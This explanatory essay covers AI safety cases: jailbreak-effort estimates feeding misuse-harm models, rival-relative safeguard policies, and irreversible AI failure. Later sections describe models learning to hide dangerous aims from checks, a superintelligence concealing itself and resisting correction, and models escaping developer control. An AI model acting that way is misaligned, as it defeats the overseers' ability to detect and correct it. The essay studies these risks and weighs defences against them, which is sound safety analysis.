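Companies in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965. The AI Security Institute worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT to write an example for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant, and summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

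1. The developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious person would need to get past them. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so it can test the parts separately and combine the results.
2. It puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which predicts how much real misuse the safeguards prevent. The model also needs to know what the assistant can help with and who might misuse it.
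3. It compares the predicted risk with a threshold chosen in advance.
4. After release, it keeps measuring the effort, for example through a bounty programme. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the assistant.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year want to use the chemistry company's assistant to poison someone. Anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm that they couldn't have caused otherwise. The company will accept $3 million of expected harm a year.

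| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | People who persist that long | Expected harm at this yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguards) | 200 | $20 million |
| 31 hours | 20 | $2 million |
| 2 hours, after someone publishes a jailbreak | 80 | $8 million |

At 31 hours the company is within its threshold. A published jailbreak adds harm at a rate of $6 million a year until the company blocks it. If there is only one, the company can stay within $3 million for the year by blocking it within two months. Because this argument includes the speed of repair, it is more useful than a pass or fail result on the day of release.

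The number of people who persist is probably the weakest assumption. Testers can measure that a jailbreak took them 31 hours, but that doesn't show how many would-be poisoners would give up before then. Serious attacks are so rare that there is little data. If 60 people persisted instead of 20, the expected harm would be $6 million, twice the threshold, with the same safeguards and test results.

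The calculation also depends on paid testers being a fair substitute for real attackers. More skilled attackers might need three hours to do what took the testers 31. Combining the results of separate tests is also risky, because the parts may share a weakness that no single test reveals, as with the three layers that missed the same 1% of attacks.

Monitoring after release also has a gap, because a bounty programme reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to report. A criminal who finds one in two hours has every reason to keep quiet, and the company's estimate would stay at 31. The company could allow for this by assuming that somebody always has an unreported jailbreak and checking whether the remaining safeguards would keep the harm below the threshold.

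Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Many AI safety cases rest largely on the fact that the developer found no problems before release. AISI's example partly addresses this objection by continuing after release. But it starts with a finished model, so it doesn't cover whether the developer should have left dangerous material out of the training data.

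They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what a company already planned to do. The chemistry company could do this by adjusting its least certain number until the total fell below $3 million. Publishing the assumptions would let outsiders try different ones. The threshold needs outside scrutiny too. Feakins and colleagues say regulators and users should help decide how much risk to tolerate, and most of the people a poisoner might harm are not the company's customers.

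### Standards that depend on rivals

AI developers' policies set thresholds for safeguards. Some are absolute and require certain safeguards whatever rivals do, while others are relative and allow weaker safeguards if rivals are already creating the same danger.

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set an absolute standard by promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

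Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is right if a pause would increase the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the risk from Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models together have a 5% chance, for a total of about 7%. A pause removes Anthropic's 2% but might raise the rivals' risk, perhaps because they gain customers and have less reason to be careful. If the rivals' risk rises to 6%, the pause still helps. If it rises to 8%, the pause does harm.

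Nobody can measure these numbers well, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate what its rivals would do. Anthropic's old promise removed that temptation because the company didn't need to estimate its rivals' reaction before stopping. But a promise does little good if the company would break it under pressure. A company can also pause without a promise, as OpenAI did when it held back parts of Astra's development.

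Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

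The reasoning resembles grading jailbreaks against a baseline, since refusing help that a rival's model already gives prevents little harm. The conditions in the clause matter because two companies that each relaxed their safeguards in response to the other could both end up with almost none. These conditions don't remove the problem entirely, because a company that stays slightly more protective than its weakest rival will still weaken its safeguards whenever the rival does.

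The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for harm a model causes by its own actions. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1% chance of helping the same terrorist group carry out an attack. The group needs only one of them, so the second model may add little to the risk. If each model instead has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the second one nearly doubles the risk, so a rival's carelessness does not excuse a developer's own.

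The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, judges companies by a more absolute standard. Its AI Safety Index of July 2025 graded seven developers, and Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. None got more than a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The Institute criticised them for racing to build such systems without adequate plans.

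Those grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise, but they show why a relative standard can mislead. Anthropic did better than its rivals and still fell far short of what the Institute thought necessary. A company may have the best safeguards in the industry and still pose more risk than the public would accept. ALARP deals with this by keeping its upper limit on risk fixed whatever competitors do. Neither company's policy has an equally firm limit. A single company has good reasons not to want one, because stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. Governments could remove that disadvantage, at least within their own borders, by imposing the same limit on every company.

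### When there may be no second attempt

Aviation authorities improved TCAS after the collision at Überlingen, and Waymo can repair its software after a crash. An irreversible harm that leaves no chance to repair the safeguard may need a different standard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI is such a case. Developers can test their methods only on models too weak to overpower humanity, but at some point they will apply those methods to a model that could. If the methods fail then, everyone dies and nobody gets to try again. Their point is that even one failure is too many, unlike the argument about the climber, in which delay makes a failure worse.

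They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't reach it after launch, and some probes have failed because conditions in space differed from those in the tests. They think a superintelligent model would be harder still, because it might work against the people trying to correct it. Its developers would rely on an untested safeguard against an adaptive attacker more capable than they are.

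*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a way to keep second attempts possible. Developers may not know how to give a model the right aims, but they could use many different checks to notice when they have failed, then go back and correct the training. These could include examining the model's internal workings and watching for suspicious behaviour. The checks would work like the bumpers along a bowling lane, which let a child who can't aim still hit the pins. Bowman has in mind the first models about as capable as people, not ones vastly more capable.

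Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, expressed a similar hope in *High-Level Hopes for AI Alignment* (2022). Developers might learn to read a model's internal workings, limit what models can do, or have AI systems check one another. None of these methods has to be perfect if together they let people notice trouble early. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it. He thinks humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence if other AI systems that followed human instructions had more resources than it did.

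The disagreement is partly about what happens after a check finds a problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have dangerous aims, and the checks catch 19 of them. If developers really correct all 19, only one dangerous model remains. But training a model until it passes a check can teach it to hide what the check looks for. If about half of the 19 learn to do that, ten or eleven dangerous models pass. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and by looking for the cause of a failure instead of just training the model until it passes.

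A safeguard's value also depends on how soon it detects a problem. If a check detects a theft a day later, the bank may still be able to reverse the payment, but detecting a poisoning a day later does nothing for the victim. Bowman's proposal depends on finding dangerous aims before the model has the power to act on them, and Barak's depends on the damage spreading slowly enough for other systems to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligent model would reveal itself before it was sure to win.

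Their argument is weaker if capability grows gradually, because developers would then see many informative failures in models slightly less capable than the first one that could overpower them. But tests on weaker models can't prove the argument right or wrong. A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in conditions like those tested, just as Waymo's record in Phoenix doesn't show how its cars would do in snow. The first model that could succeed in taking control would be in a situation that no earlier model had been in.

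In the hopeful version of the example, the checks cut the number of dangerous models released from 20 in 100 to one, but the remaining risk is still high by the standards of other industries. If one such model could kill everyone, and developers released one new model a year, each person's yearly risk would be 1%, a hundred times the British limit for the public. To meet that limit, the checks would have to miss no more than one dangerous model in 2,000, instead of one in 20. Someone can therefore accept that Bowman's bumpers are well worth building and still think they don't justify building the model.

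Developers don't have to rely on a model for everything at once. A check that misses one error in 20 may be good enough for a model that edits documents, because people can restore an earlier version. The same check is too weak for a model that can release copies of itself to the public, since nobody can recall them. Companies could require much stronger evidence before allowing actions they can't reverse. That would help most if Bowman and Barak are right that errors become visible early. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the limits on what the model may do are themselves a safeguard that has to work the first time.
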